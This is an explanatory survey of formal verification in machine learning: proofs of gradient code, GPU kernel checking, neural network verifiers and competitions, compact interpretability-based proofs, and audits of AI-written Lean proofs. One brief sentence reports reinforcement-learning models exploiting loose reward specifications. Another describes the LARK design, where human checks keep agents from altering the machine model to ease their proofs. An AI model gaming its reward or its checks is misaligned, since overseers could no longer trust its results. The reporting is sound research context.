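Let w = 2, b = 1, x = 3 and y = 5. The prediction is 7, the error e = wx + b − y is 2, and the loss is 4.

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, works backwards from the loss. The derivative of e² is 2e, which is 4 here, so the loss changes 4 times as fast as the error. The error changes at the same rate as b, so the derivative for b is also 4. The error changes x times as fast as w, so the derivative for w is 4 × 3 = 12. In a large network, software chains many such steps together, which is called automatic differentiation.

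If the program is called back, a proof assistant would check this theorem: for all real numbers w, b, x and y,

back(w, b, x, y) = (∂L/∂w, ∂L/∂b) = (2ex, 2e).

Suppose the programmer forgot the factor x, and the program returns 4 for w instead of 12. The sign is still right, so training would still reduce the loss on this example. If the model did worse than expected, an engineer might well blame the data. An attempt to prove the program correct would get stuck on 2e = 2ex, which is false in general. The right-hand side is what the program should have returned.

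Engineers usually test a gradient by changing a parameter slightly. Raising w to 2.001 raises the loss from 4 to 4.012009, so the slope is 12.009. This test would catch the missing x, but it checks only one point and has to tolerate small differences, so it can miss a small or rare error.

### Certigrad

Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, were the first to build a machine learning system this way. They wrote their system, Certigrad, in an early version of Lean. It trains networks that draw random numbers as they run, so each gradient it computes is only a noisy estimate. The main theorem is that these estimates are right on average:

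E[backprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇E[cost(g, X)].

Here g is the network, θ its parameters, X the values it computes, and E the average over the random draws. Ordinary tests are poor at finding such mistakes because the noise hides small errors in the average.

The theorem requires, among other conditions, that the gradients and averages exist, and the team wrote a tactic to prove these conditions for particular networks. They used it on a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them, and trained the network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The loss fell at the same rate as in Google's TensorFlow, but each pass through the data took 7% longer on two processor cores. The proof doesn't slow the program down, because Lean checks it before the program runs. The method "increased the overall workload substantially" during development, but the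 proof exposed two mistakes in a short piece of code for reusing intermediate results.

Certigrad still relied on a lot that had not been proved. The team assumed the basic facts of calculus as axioms, and one false axiom makes everything provable. For example, an axiom that x/x = 1 for every x, including zero, would imply that 0 = 1. To run the program, they also had to replace exact real numbers with rounded ones, which they admit technically invalidates the theorem. They also had to use Eigen, a fast but unverified library, for the matrix operations.

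### TorchLean

Most engineers write networks in PyTorch, export them to another format, and give the exported copy to a verification tool. If the copy handles some detail differently, a valid proof about it may not hold for the network that runs. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) avoids the export. A developer writes the network in Lean, in a style close to PyTorch's, and TorchLean represents it as a graph of operations such as matrix multiplication. Each operation has one definition in Lean, and TorchLean uses the same graph to run the network, differentiate it and prove properties of it.

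The graph G stands for a function from inputs to outputs, written ⟦G⟧. The gradient theorem is

backprop(G, x, ȳ) = (D⟦G⟧(x))ᵀ ȳ,

where D⟦G⟧(x) is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, including the parameters, and ȳ picks the combination of outputs to differentiate. If the only output is the loss, ȳ is 1 and the result is the ordinary gradient, which for w and b in the example above is (12, 4). The derivative is the one defined in Mathlib, where the rules of calculus are theorems and not axioms.

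Lean checks the backward step of each operation separately. For a layer Wx + b, that step has to multiply by the transpose of W. A general argument then extends the result to any graph made of verified operations, which include convolution, softmax and simple forms of attention. The theorem doesn't apply at points where the derivative doesn't exist, such as zero for ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. It also doesn't yet cover complete GPT-style networks or the masked blocks they consist of. The proof that the graph means the same as the source program covers only a restricted class of programs.

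Rounding needs separate treatment because Lean's built-in floating-point numbers rely on outside code that its kernel cannot reason about. TorchLean therefore lets the same graph use different kinds of number. Gradient theorems use exact real numbers. A rounding model computes each operation exactly and then rounds, so a proof can add up the errors. A bit-level model reproduces standard 32-bit arithmetic, including infinities and NaN ("not a number", the result of dividing zero by zero). Lean has checked that the rounding model and the bit-level model agree on basic arithmetic as long as every result is finite. It is still an assumption that a real chip behaves like the bit-level model. The bit-level model is also slow. One stage of designing a small neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds in TorchLean, roughly 80,000 times as long.

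A language model uses attention to relate each position in a text to the others. FlashAttention computes attention in small tiles, so the GPU never has to store the whole table of comparisons. George and colleagues proved that FlashAttention equals ordinary attention, but their definition of FlashAttention ignores the tile sizes, and in the simplified code they print, the two operations are equal by definition. The theorem would justify a compiler in swapping one for the other. As they point out, it doesn't verify any GPU code that does the tiling, which is where a programmer is likely to make a mistake.

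TorchLean can also use results from programs that nobody has verified, provided they come with a certificate. To show that small changes to an image cannot alter a network's answer, for example, an outside solver supplies bounds on the values inside the network, and a checker in Lean recomputes the steps. The aim is a theorem of the form

check(G, Φ, C) = true implies Φ(⟦G⟧),

where Φ is the property and C the certificate. CompCert handles the assignment of registers in much the same way.

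To run faster, TorchLean can call GPU code, including NVIDIA's matrix library, but Lean's proofs do not cover that code. TorchLean tests whether the GPU code agrees with the definitions and lists this agreement as an assumption.

### GPU kernels

A GPU kernel is a program that thousands of GPU threads run at once, and is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. GPU kernels do most of the arithmetic in training and inference, and AI agents now write many of them. A common test is to run a kernel on a few random inputs and accept it if the output is close to a reference. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shrestha (2026) applied stricter tests to 2,638 machine-written GPU kernels that had passed a test of this kind. Of these, 39.5% had faults that rounding error could not explain.

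Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, present Volta, a tool that proves two GPU kernels compute the same function. One of their examples is softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. With two scores, the first share is

exp(x₁) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂)).

FlashAttention uses a version that subtracts the larger score, M, from both:

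exp(x₁ − M) / (exp(x₁ − M) + exp(x₂ − M)).

Volta runs both programs on symbols instead of numbers to get a formula from each, then proves the two formulas equal. Here, multiplying the top and bottom of the second formula by exp(M) gives the first. In the team's tests, comparing the formulas never took more than three minutes.

Newer GPU kernels are harder to check because some threads load the next block of data while others are still working on the current one. If the loading threads get ahead, they overwrite numbers that the others haven't read yet. *SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) first proves that the instructions to wait impose the same order on every possible run. It then checks that this order determines which operation comes first whenever two use the same memory in conflicting ways. If so, the output cannot depend on timing, and the tool can compare formulas as Volta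 does.

SentryWard verified 105 of 189 GPU kernel configurations from 12 widely used libraries and compilers, with a median time of 15 seconds, and flagged 64. The work led to fixes in four libraries, including vLLM, which many companies use to run language models. A faulty kernel in FlashMLA, another of the four, had passed all 1,534 of its tests but failed 637 after the team inserted a delay at the risky point. Of 21 configurations from the FlashAttention library, SentryWard verified two and flagged 16. Some of the flagged problems have no effect at present. In one case, NVIDIA's compiler happens to add the wait the programmer left out.

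Companies may also want such a tool for speed, because it can identify waits that a GPU kernel doesn't need. Removing them made kernels up to 15% faster, although the median gain was only 1%.

Other teams write full proofs in Lean. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) models PTX, the low-level language into which NVIDIA's tools translate GPU programs, and proves a simple implementation of FlashAttention correct. Unlike TorchLean's proofs, this one covers actual tiling code, though not the fastest versions of FlashAttention. *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean* (Sutter, 2026) reports that another PTX project proved 83 of 149 GPU kernel instances correct and exposed 38 bugs. In the system that *LARK* (2026) describes, agents write the proofs, but human experts check the model of the machine before the system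 receives any GPU kernel, so an agent cannot adjust the model to make its proof easier.

As with ordinary software, weaker properties are easier to prove. *ProofWright* reports proofs of memory and thread safety for 74% of a set of machine-written GPU kernels, but proofs of correct output only for some kernels that process each number separately. *Provably Safe and Fast GPU Kernels in Rust* (Pasham, 2026) gives Lean proofs of safety only, so a kernel that subtracted where it should add would still pass.

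### Compilers and training on many machines

A machine learning compiler rearranges a network's operations to make it faster, for example by replacing XW₁ + XW₂ with X(W₁ + W₂), which saves a matrix multiplication. Leroy proved the CompCert compiler correct for every program it compiles, but such a proof would be hard to write and maintain for machine learning compilers, which are large and change often. Translation validation takes less work because it only checks the result of each compilation. Volta and SentryWard can help with this because they work on PTX, whichever compiler or agent produced it.

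The project *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* has 48 theorems about gradients, some for whole network architectures. Because it relies on an unverified compiler, it accepts the gradients computed by the hardware only after three independent tests agree.

Developers train large models on many GPUs, which adds another chance for error. One way to split the work is to cut X into a left half X₁ and a right half X₂, and W into a top half W₁ and a bottom half W₂. Then

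XW = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂,

so two GPUs can compute one product each and add the results. If the program skips the addition, the numbers are wrong but still have the right shape, and training may carry on. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) proposes a checker that takes the one-machine and many-machine versions of a computation and applies algebraic rules to both, looking for a form they share. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes TrainVerify, which proves that a plan for distributed training is mathematically equivalent to a specification of the model. To cope with the largest models, it works in stages and on smaller matrices.

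A proof about the plan still assumes that the GPU kernels and communication code carry it out correctly. Developers mostly rely on tests to check this. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) describes a system that runs a training step in two modes and compares the gradients. The system's losses over a 1,000-step run were almost identical to a baseline's, but the paper states that the comparison is not a complete proof of numerical equivalence.

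### Rounding, closed chips and changing code

Volta and SentryWard treat numbers as exact, which can hide a serious fault. If a softmax score is 100, exp(100) is too large for a 32-bit float, so the plain version divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN, while the version that subtracts M gives the right answer. The two versions are equal in exact arithmetic, so Volta's proof is valid even though the plain version fails when run.

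Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ is 0, because 10⁸ + 1 rounds to 10⁸, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 is 1. A GPU that adds gradients in whatever order its threads finish may give a slightly different answer each time.

A realistic gradient theorem therefore has to allow some error δ, but it is hard to choose a useful one. When a program adds n numbers one after another, a standard bound on the worst possible error is roughly

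n × u × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

where u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit numbers. For a million numbers, that allows an error of 6% of their combined size. Real errors are usually far smaller, and a bug could easily fit inside the allowance. If the program adds the numbers in pairs, then adds those results in pairs, and so on, about 20 takes the place of n and the bound becomes very tight. But then the GPU has to keep to that order, which may cost speed.

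NVIDIA's secrecy is another obstacle. Driscoll and colleagues describe PTX as the lowest level that NVIDIA documents. *Reverse Engineering the CUDA Software Stack* (Stapleton, 2026) notes that the compiler, the driver library and the mathematics libraries are all proprietary. A proof about PTX therefore relies on NVIDIA's compiler, which outsiders cannot inspect, to translate PTX into machine code correctly. The proofs about compiled libraries and Signal didn't depend on a compiler. Outsiders can reverse-engineer a chip, as Stapleton did for one model, or measure how it behaves. But measurements can only test a chip's behavior, not prove it, and someone has to repeat the work for the next chip.

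The code also changes constantly. Vu and Tan note in *Racer* (2026) that programmers rewrite the same operations for each GPU generation, number format and programming language. Automatic tools handle these changes best. A developer could run a 15-second check after every change, although SentryWard needs a separate check for each set of matrix sizes.

Even if every component has a proof, someone still has to show that the data centre is running those components. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, can confirm that a stored program hasn't changed, but not that the machine is running it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities with fixed software, one-way data links and formally verified protocols, mainly to protect models from theft and tampering. RAND thinks such facilities could be built today, but recommends them for uses such as national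 security because the restrictions would be impractical for most other uses.

Checking individual GPU kernels for timing and algebra errors is already close to practical, since it is automatic, takes seconds and works on production code. It could become routine within a year or two. A proof that covers everything from the loss function down to the chip and accounts for rounding is further away, and how soon it is possible depends partly on what chip makers are willing to publish.

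### What correct training code leaves open

Such a proof would show that training did what its code specified, but not that the network learned what its developers wanted. In the one-layer example, the gradient of 12 for w is correct when y is 5, and training lowers the prediction from 7. If someone recorded y as 5 when the right answer was 9, the verified program would still lower the prediction, even though it was already too low.

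Accurate data doesn't guarantee that the trained network will behave as intended, because the loss measures performance only on the training examples, and many different networks can score well on those. George and colleagues define the objectives of several self-supervised methods, in which a network learns by predicting hidden parts of its data, but do not try to prove that training on these objectives produces useful representations.

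In reinforcement learning, the reward may be faulty. A proof that the gradients were correct would not have stopped Tan's models from exploiting loose specifications, because the program rewarded them for doing so.

When a model misbehaves, a proof that the training code is correct at least lets developers rule out bugs in that code and concentrate on the data and the objective. Any guarantee about the trained network also requires verified inference code, because the guarantee covers the function that the weights define, and a faulty GPU kernel computes a different function.

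## Proofs about trained neural networks

To prove that a trained network has a stated property, a program called a verifier has to work out what the network's weights compute. It either proves the property, finds a counterexample (an input that violates it) or runs out of time. The property is usually local robustness, which means that no small change to a given image alters the label the network assigns it, as in the stop-sign example.

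### Ranges and straight lines

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces every number in the network with a range. Take a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each ReLU unit outputs something between 0 and 1, so adding the two ranges gives y ≤ 2. The true maximum is 1, because x and −x cannot both be positive. Intervals miss this because they treat the two units as if they had nothing to do with each other.

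Interval bounds take little compute, but they widen quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, used intervals instead of a tighter method for some inner layers. This changed the output bounds by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer network.

The tighter method is CROWN, which encloses each ReLU unit between two straight lines. If the unit's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

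λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope λ from 0 to 1. In the example l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (−x + 1)/2. When CROWN adds these, x cancels and the result is y ≤ 1, which is exact. CROWN follows the lines back from the output to the original input, so it can use cancellations of this kind across many layers. A refinement, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes λ to get the best bound. Zonotopes, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes, also preserve cancellations, by writing every value as a sum of shared uncertain terms.

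Straight lines are not always enough. Consider

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − ½)

over the same range of x. It rises from 0 at x = 0 to ½ at x = ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Intervals give f ≤ 1, and the best choice of lines gives f ≤ ¾. If a developer wanted to prove that f never exceeds 0.6, both methods would fail even though the property is true.

### Splitting into cases

Branch-and-bound closes such gaps by splitting a problem in two at an undecided ReLU unit, one whose input could be positive or negative. Each half fixes the sign of the input, so the unit either passes its input through unchanged or outputs zero, and the verifier no longer has to approximate it.

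In the first example, if x ≥ 0 then y = x, and if x < 0 then y = −x. Both cases give y ≤ 1. In the second example, f is 0 when x < 0. When x ≥ 0, the first unit outputs exactly x, and a line with slope ½ for the second gives

f ≤ x − 2 × ½ × (x − ½) = ½.

One split therefore proves the property that the lines alone could not.

With n undecided units there can be 2ⁿ cases. For 300 units that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to examine. But a verifier can drop a group of cases once its bounds prove the property for all of them. The second example had two undecided units and needed only one split. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, bounds thousands of cases at once on a GPU. Another, NeuralSAT, uses a technique from SAT solvers to record combinations of unit states that cannot occur, so it never explores them again.

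### What NP-completeness implies

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows a method that solves every instance of such a problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists think none exists.

The proof turns logical formulas into networks. Each variable in the formula becomes an input between 0 and 1. Some ReLU units compute an output that reaches 1 only if the formula is true, and others compute a second output that is positive whenever any input is neither 0 nor 1. Input values that make the first output 1 and the second 0 are a solution of the formula. So a verifier that was fast on every network could also solve every formula quickly.

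This result concerns the worst case, so it does not imply that any particular trained network is hard to verify. SAT is also hard in the worst case, yet solvers handle many large SAT problems easily in practice. The field's annual competition includes 100 networks built from random formulas in this way, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four verifiers settled all of them. The result also applies only to verifiers that must always reach an answer. CROWN does not have to, which is why it is fast on every network.

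A proof that a network has no counterexample to a property may have to be very long, even though a counterexample is just a single input. Unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which few experts expect, some networks have true properties with no reasonably short proof in any system of logic, so even the most capable prover could not find one. Nobody knows how often trained networks have such properties.

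### The record since 2017

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. It consists of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five numbers that describe the situation in the air and scores five possible pieces of advice. The properties they checked restrict the advice across a range of situations. These properties have a clear meaning for safety because each input is a physical quantity.

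Reluplex is an SMT solver built on the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear inequalities. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, Reluplex lets a unit's input and output be inconsistent temporarily, repairs the inconsistencies as it goes, and splits a unit into cases only when it has to. It could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods. The original runs on ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 standard ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, often in about two seconds.

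The annual competition, VNN-COMP, began in 2020. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, α,β-CROWN won every edition from 2021 to 2024, and it won again in 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 verifiers and 30 sets. The table gives the winner's results on some of the 2026 sets.

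| Networks | First used | Parameters | Property | Settled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 2017 | 13,000 | Advice stays within limits across a range of situations | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16, photographs | 2022 | 138 million | Label survives small changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100, small images | 2022 | 2.5–3.8 million | Label survives small changes to all pixels | 160 of 200 |
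| Traffic signs | 2023 | 0.9–1.8 million | Label survives small changes to all pixels | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| Small vision transformers | 2023 | about 70,000 | Label survives small changes to all pixels | 123 of 200 |
| Sentence classifiers | 2024 | 4,000 | Class survives rewording | 1,080 of 1,080 |

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems, or 94%, finding proofs for 1,982 and counterexamples for the other 1,182. Scores from different years are hard to compare because the problems and time limits change. The organisers' ideas for future editions include problem sets designed to track progress over time.

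The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. One set in the competition contains image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs that vary, and the winner settled 20 of the set's 21 problems. The vision transformers are about a thousandth of that size, but all 3,072 of their inputs can vary. Transformers also use attention, which multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and straight lines approximate such products poorly. The transformer set deliberately left out images that a simple method could already verify, so 123 of 200 understates how often verification works on these networks.

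A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This could be a real advance, but ACT settled only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems and gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The transformer set also excludes most images with known counterexamples, so a false proof could easily have gone unnoticed.

Wrong answers are a general weakness of these tools. NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong answers in the 2026 main track, and even the winner gave one. A verifier is a large, fast program with no small kernel to check its work, so its results are less trustworthy than a proof in Lean. The organisers want verifiers to produce checkable proofs eventually, and TorchLean, the Lean framework for neural networks, can already check some certificates of this kind. Rounding is another source of doubt, and George and colleagues cite research in which numerical errors broke robustness guarantees that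 held for exact numbers.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works for much larger networks because it doesn't analyze their internals. It builds a new classifier, g, from an existing classifier, f. To label an image, g adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs f on each copy, and returns the most common label.

Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and f gives the top label with probability at least p, where p is more than ½. A standard theorem guarantees that g's label will survive any change to the image smaller than

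R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, then R is about 1.16. A photograph of the size VGG-16 uses has 150,528 pixel values, each between 0 and 1. If the change is spread evenly, each value can move by only about 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary image file.

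The guarantee is also probabilistic, because nobody can compute p exactly. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence. The estimate, and so the guarantee, has up to a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. According to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, formal verification provides guarantees but faces "serious scalability challenges", while statistical methods suit the uncertainty in AI models but "can only provide probabilistic guarantees".

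The guarantee applies to g, not to the original f. A company relying on it would have to deploy g, which runs the network many times for each answer. That might be practical for a filter that labels requests as safe or unsafe. But g is less useful for a chatbot, because its answers to noisy copies of a question would rarely be identical, so there would be no clear majority to return.

### Transformers and language models

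A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens, so nobody could test more than a negligible share of them. A proof can sometimes cover that many inputs. Claude's crash proofs for software libraries covered far more, which was possible because the code handles almost all files in a few similar ways. Nobody has found a comparable way to group a language model's prompts.

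Researchers therefore work with small sets of similar texts. The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP perform two safety tasks, detecting when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine and detecting risky medical queries. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a classifier with 128 hidden units labels the result. The verifier checks a box in this 30-dimensional space that contains many rewordings of one sentence. The winning verifier settled all 1,080 problems, but 662 of the answers were counterexamples. Some of these may be harmless, because a box also contains points that no real sentence would produce. The proofs also don't cover the language model, which is by far the larger network.

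*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces adjustable bounds that verify many cases earlier methods could not. Their advantage over those methods grows with the depth of the network, which is encouraging because loose bounds are most harmful in deep networks.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) comes closest to proving something about a real language model. Researchers often study a language model through stand-in networks, each of which imitates one layer and breaks its activity into features that people can label. A safety auditor might watch for a feature about pathogens, for example. Ladner and Althoff found that swapping a word for a synonym could change the most active features, even though the sentence still meant much the same. They then used a verifier to prove limits on how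 much a stand-in for a layer of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, could differ from that layer.

The limits were fairly tight in the first layers and much looser in later ones. Ladner and Althoff retrained the stand-in for layer 6 to make it easier to verify, which reduced its proved error by about 90%. Still, they could prove for only two or three of its 20 most active features that the feature would stay active when the wording changed. They attribute much of this to GPT-2's own lack of robustness, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases.

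Each of these proofs covers a single layer. No verifier could follow a set of sentences through all of GPT-2, so Ladner and Althoff used sample rewordings to build a separate set of possible values at each layer. A proof about the whole model would have to show that every allowed rewording stays inside those sets.

Memory is one practical obstacle to verifying larger models. In a test by Vorobyov and Ilyushin, a single wide layer had about 4 GB of weights, but computing the bounds for a large batch of inputs took nearly 27 GB. Splitting the work between two GPUs halved the memory needed on each. For deeper networks, they divided the weights between GPUs, which cut peak memory by 34–39% without changing the bounds. But during branch-and-bound, most of the memory went to the adjustable slopes for each ReLU unit, which this method does not divide.

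More GPUs alone would not close the remaining gap. A language model with a trillion parameters, a size that open models have already reached, is about 14 million times as large as the vision transformers in VNN-COMP. If the size of transformer that verifiers can handle grew tenfold every year, reaching a trillion parameters would still take about seven years. There is little reason to expect even that pace, since the competition has used the same small transformers since 2023 and the winner still leaves over a third of the problems unsolved. Even then, verifiers would only be proving that the model is robust to tiny changes in its input, which is much less than people want to know about a chatbot.

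### Shorter proofs through understanding

Bound propagation uses no knowledge of what a network has learned. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such knowledge could shorten proofs. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the algorithm inside a trained network from its weights.

They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. The aim was to prove a lower limit b on accuracy over all inputs:

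(share of inputs answered correctly) ≥ b.

This is a global property, unlike robustness around one image. Each proof has two parts: a general argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this design, and the result of running that calculation on a particular network. The second part is much longer, so the team measured a proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations in the calculation.

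The most obvious proof is to run the network on every input. This gives the exact accuracy, but it takes about 140 trillion operations and would be infeasible for anything much larger.

To do better, the team studied how the networks work. The networks give more attention to larger numbers, and each step up in value multiplies the attention by about 3.4. They then copy to the output the number that gets the most attention. The order of the numbers has little effect.

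Because of how attention averages its inputs, a network that is right on certain simple sequences must also be right on more complicated ones. The simple sequences contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. Checking only these sequences proves an accuracy of 95% in about 34 million operations, whereas checking every sequence would take roughly four million times as many.

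Even shorter proofs avoid looking at three numbers at once. They estimate parts of the calculation separately and assume the worst about each. But the worst case for one part may require the last number to be 5 while the worst case for another requires it to be 60, and no real input can satisfy both. The team reduced the resulting error by moving the average effect of the shared number from one part to the other before taking the worst cases. This doubled the proved accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

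| Proof strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Consider two numbers at a time, with averages moved | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Consider two numbers at a time, without moving averages | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also simplify the attention calculation | 4 million | 67.5% |
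| Also simplify the direct path from input to output, with a crude error estimate | 2 million | 0.0003% |

Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to use more understanding of the network. The accuracy of that understanding also mattered, since among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was stronger for networks that matched the simplified description more closely. This evidence comes from a single toy task, but the conclusion is plausible because a proof can skip a case only if there is a reason the case must turn out like the others.

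The last row of the table shows how badly approximation can go wrong. The team saw the same problem in the attention calculation, which combines several matrices. One simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, accounts for almost all of the combined result, so approximating the combined matrix by that pattern causes little error. But when the team approximated each smaller matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the estimated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the resulting proof guaranteed nothing.

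Suppose a large model has 100 steps that each add an error of up to 1. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel and the total is around 10. If nothing else is known about the errors, a proof has to allow for 100. If each layer could also double the errors it received, the allowance would grow a million-fold over 20 layers. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why the errors stay small. They suggest that researchers may have to settle for arguments about typical errors instead of the worst case, which would no longer be proofs in the usual sense.

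Their networks also lacked the multi-layer perceptrons that make up a large part of real language models. Later work has applied the idea more widely, but still to limited tasks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which cites two follow-up papers, presents compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations of a network, since a better explanation leads to a stronger guarantee. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) extracts the part of a transformer that performs a given task, then uses a solver to check, over a finite set of inputs, claims such as whether a particular connection is necessary. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is an attempt to extend findings about one input to a bounded neighbourhood around it.

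### Whether a stronger prover would help

AI has already improved the tools. In two months, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used Claude Code to build Vibecheck, a verifier that came second at VNN-COMP 2026. It settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and gave no wrong answers in the main track. Most of its rivals had years of research behind them. Because Vibecheck mostly combines known methods, it is better evidence that AI can build good verifiers quickly than that AI can overcome their limits. AI may also help invent new methods. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) uses language models to write new rules for computing bounds and checks that the rules are sound.

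Compact proofs are probably the larger opportunity. Gross and colleagues had to study a one-layer network in detail before they could write their proofs. AI agents could study much larger networks, guess how each part works and try thousands of proof strategies. Wrong guesses would only waste computing time, because they would lead to weak guarantees, not false ones.

But a short proof exists only if the network has structure to exploit. Suppose a network has memorised random labels for a million images. The labels follow no pattern, so a proof that the network gets them all right has to check every image, no matter how clever the prover is. The network that finds the largest of four numbers is at the other extreme, since one rule explains nearly everything it does. A language model presumably contains both general rules and a great many separate facts and habits. Nobody knows how much of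 its behaviour the rules explain.

Developers could instead train networks to be easier to verify. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes a theoretical result that for any robust network, there is another that behaves almost identically and can be verified with simple interval bounds. However, constructing it would probably take an exponential amount of work.

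In practice, developers penalize loose bounds during training, which lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, on which ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy. The network with the highest provable robustness labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66% would keep their correct label if every pixel changed by up to 2 of the 255 brightness steps. For changes of up to 8 steps, the figures for a network of the same design fell to 57% and 35%. A wider network for the 2-step case was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but only 60% of its labels were provable, and more than twice as many proof attempts timed out.

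An aircraft manufacturer might accept lower accuracy in return for a guarantee, especially for a small network with a few physical inputs. A company that sells a general chatbot has much less reason to, because its customers would notice the loss of ability at once and the guarantee would cover only small changes to the input. Better provers would make these proofs easier, but researchers would still need a way to train large models that are both capable and easy enough to prove things about.

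## Audits of machine-written proofs

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers that its models had written. They offered full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, according to DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. In November a blog for mathematicians learning Lean explained how far to trust such code. The post, Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), sets out four questions:

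1. Does the formal statement match the one in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the accepted axioms?
4. Does a second, independent kernel accept it?

For many of the papers, nobody had yet answered all four questions. The post's author had no reason to expect failures, and anyone could run the tests. By then, three papers had been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

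Compiling the code can be hard for an outsider. When Anthropic asked the same author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's own computer ran out of memory. To compile the proof, the author had to borrow a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory from Anthropic.

The larger gap was between the papers and their formal statements. Of 290 results with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. For instance, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

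A website that publishes machine-checked results then used the four questions to audit its own 26 Lean files. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that six kernels accepted every file, though two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. Thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

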